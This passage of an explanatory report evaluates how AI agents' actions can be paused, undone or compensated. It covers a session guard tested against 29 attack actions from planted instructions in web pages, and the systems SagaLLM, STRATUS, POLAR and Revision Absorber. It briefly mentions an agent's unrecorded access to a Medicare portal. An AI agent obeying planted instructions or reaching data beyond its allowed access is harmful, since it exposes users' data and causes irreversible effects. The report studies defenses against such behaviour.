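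| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule, but led to nine more requests in the harmless runs. It does no better than the simple rule unless web reading is treated as a possible disclosure. That assumption is reasonable, but the result supports this one precaution more than the whole scheme of classes. The researchers had also hoped the guard would reduce the number of requests, but it didn't.

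A replay can't show how much harm the guard would have prevented. Nobody was there to accept or refuse the requests, and people often approve dangerous ones. A refusal would also have changed the rest of the run. The 29 actions are also a selected group, because the researchers left out the 18 successful attacks that they couldn't tie to one action.

Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added text to it, so that the guard no longer needed to request permission. This removed one request from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions. The guard still paused all 29 attack actions, but the imbalance is a warning that a saved copy makes a change easier to reverse without showing that anybody wanted it.

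### Systems that automate recovery

Four research systems automate different parts of this work.

| System | When it steps in | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A step in a job fails | A compensating action for each step |
| STRATUS | An attempted repair to a cloud service goes badly | A checkpoint and a record of the actions taken |
| POLAR | The agent is about to change something | A hand-written list of which tools undo which |
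| Revision Absorber | The user changes the instructions | A class for each tool, and a way to undo or compensate for it where one exists |

According to Ding and colleagues, SagaLLM writes compensating actions in advance, saves checkpoints, and uses separate agents to validate the work. They object that it assumes the compensating actions exist and the earlier state can be reconstructed. These assumptions fail when an action has an irreversible outside effect.

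STRATUS maintains cloud services, where an attempted repair can make an outage worse. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system groups its changes into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, so it can reverse the latest one first. The system keeps or undoes a transaction based on a score for the problem's severity. Because a separate agent handles the undoing, the agent that made the mistake doesn't have to reconstruct from memory what it did. But an undo agent can reverse only what its tools can reach, so it couldn't reverse "emailed the customers" even if the stack recorded it.

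POLAR, a system built by Kang and colleagues, blocks actions before they run but doesn't carry out recovery. Before the agent changes a record, POLAR searches for a sequence of tools that would undo the change. Each step's score is the list-writer's confidence in the undo multiplied by the share of value it would preserve. For a booking with a confidence of 0.95 and a cancellation fee that counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so the agent could make this booking. If the fee counted as a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the booking.

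Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, the score of the larger open model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. One likely reason is that POLAR kept blocking returns and exchanges, which are hard to undo but are often what the customer wants.

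The airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. In one variation, the researchers let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in a separate run. Weak models may do better when something stops them from changing bookings. Kang and colleagues also built a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach for comparison, which beat the unguarded agent in seven of the 18 combinations, but none of these scores measures prevented harm.

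The Revision Absorber is Zhai and colleagues' method for handling a change of instructions partway through a task:

1. It goes through the agent's past actions from the beginning and has a language model check each compensable or irreversible one against the new instructions.
2. At the first conflict, it stops searching. It then undoes or compensates for that action and the ones after it, as far as their classes allow.
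3. It cuts the agent's working memory back to just before the conflict, and the agent makes a new plan from there.

This can undo actions the user still wants. If a conflicting proposal went out before the agent booked a photographer, the method cancels the booking too.

In the 1,008 runs with simulated tools, a full restart discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps as the Revision Absorber did, with no statistically clear difference in quality. But the Revision Absorber didn't save computation overall. It used about 137,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, compared with 117,000 for restarting.

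The 14.6-fold reduction also depends heavily on when the revisions arrived, which left the method at most about one step to discard. In separate runs with a scripted stand-in for the model, the researchers had the revision arrive after all compensable and irreversible actions were complete. The method then discarded 2.10 steps and a restart discarded 7.67, a reduction of less than fourfold.

Quality also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the Revision Absorber scored 2.07 out of 5, compared with 2.48 for restarting and 2.08 for ignoring the user's new instructions. Preserving earlier steps is of little use if the agent can't then make a sensible new plan.

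### How little research covers rollback

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Of these, 269 cover retrieving stored information and 27, or about 6%, offer any way to roll something back. Those 27 include systems that only correct an agent's own memory or reverse a half-finished job, so fewer than 27 can undo an effect that has already reached the outside world. The survey doesn't count those separately.

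These are counts of papers, so they don't show how often a real company can reverse an agent's mistake. The count of 27 is also approximate. A second person classified a sample and agreed with the first on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as covering rollback. Even if the count were several times higher, far fewer works would cover rollback than retrieval. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds or what it costs, so a company choosing among these systems has little evidence on either.

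### What preparation costs

Holding an action delays every correct run as well as the occasional wrong one. Suppose one price list in 50 contains a serious error, a ten-minute hold lets someone catch half of those, and a wrong mailing costs $1,000. The hold then saves an average of 1/50 × 1/2 × $1,000 = $10 per mailing, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. It probably does for a routine price list, but delaying a warning that a lamp can catch fire could cost far more.

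Conditions can also change during a delay. A manager might approve an email at nine, but the product it promotes may have sold out by the time it goes out at five. Ding and colleagues describe a design that checks again, just before a delayed action runs, whether the conditions behind the approval still hold. If they don't, the action doesn't run until somebody approves it again, which adds to the delay.

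Storing copies of a price list is cheap, but storing copies of a large database that an agent changes hundreds of times a day is expensive. Ding and colleagues describe a system that can reconstruct any earlier state exactly because it logs every event, but the log never stops growing. Deleting old copies saves space, but the company then has to guess how long a mistake might go unnoticed. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its agent's access to the Medicare portal. A company that kept copies for only 30 days would have none from before a mistake it discovered after 54.

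Keeping everything creates a different problem if the copies contain personal data. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence of what an agent did, but if it contains someone's medical record, the company can't erase that record on request. The company can instead keep sensitive contents in a separate store with its own deletion date, and put only a reference to them in the permanent log. After that date, it can still show that the agent changed the record, but it can't restore the old version.

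An undo feature can also make people careless. A company that believes it can reverse anything may give the agent wider access or check its work less often. That belief may rest on a backup nobody has tried to restore. POLAR has a similar weakness, because it can approve an irreversible action if its list includes an inverse for the tool but omits one of the tool's outside effects. A company can test its recovery process by having the agent make a deliberate mistake on dummy data, having a colleague add later work, and timing how long it takes to remove the mistake without losing the colleague's work.
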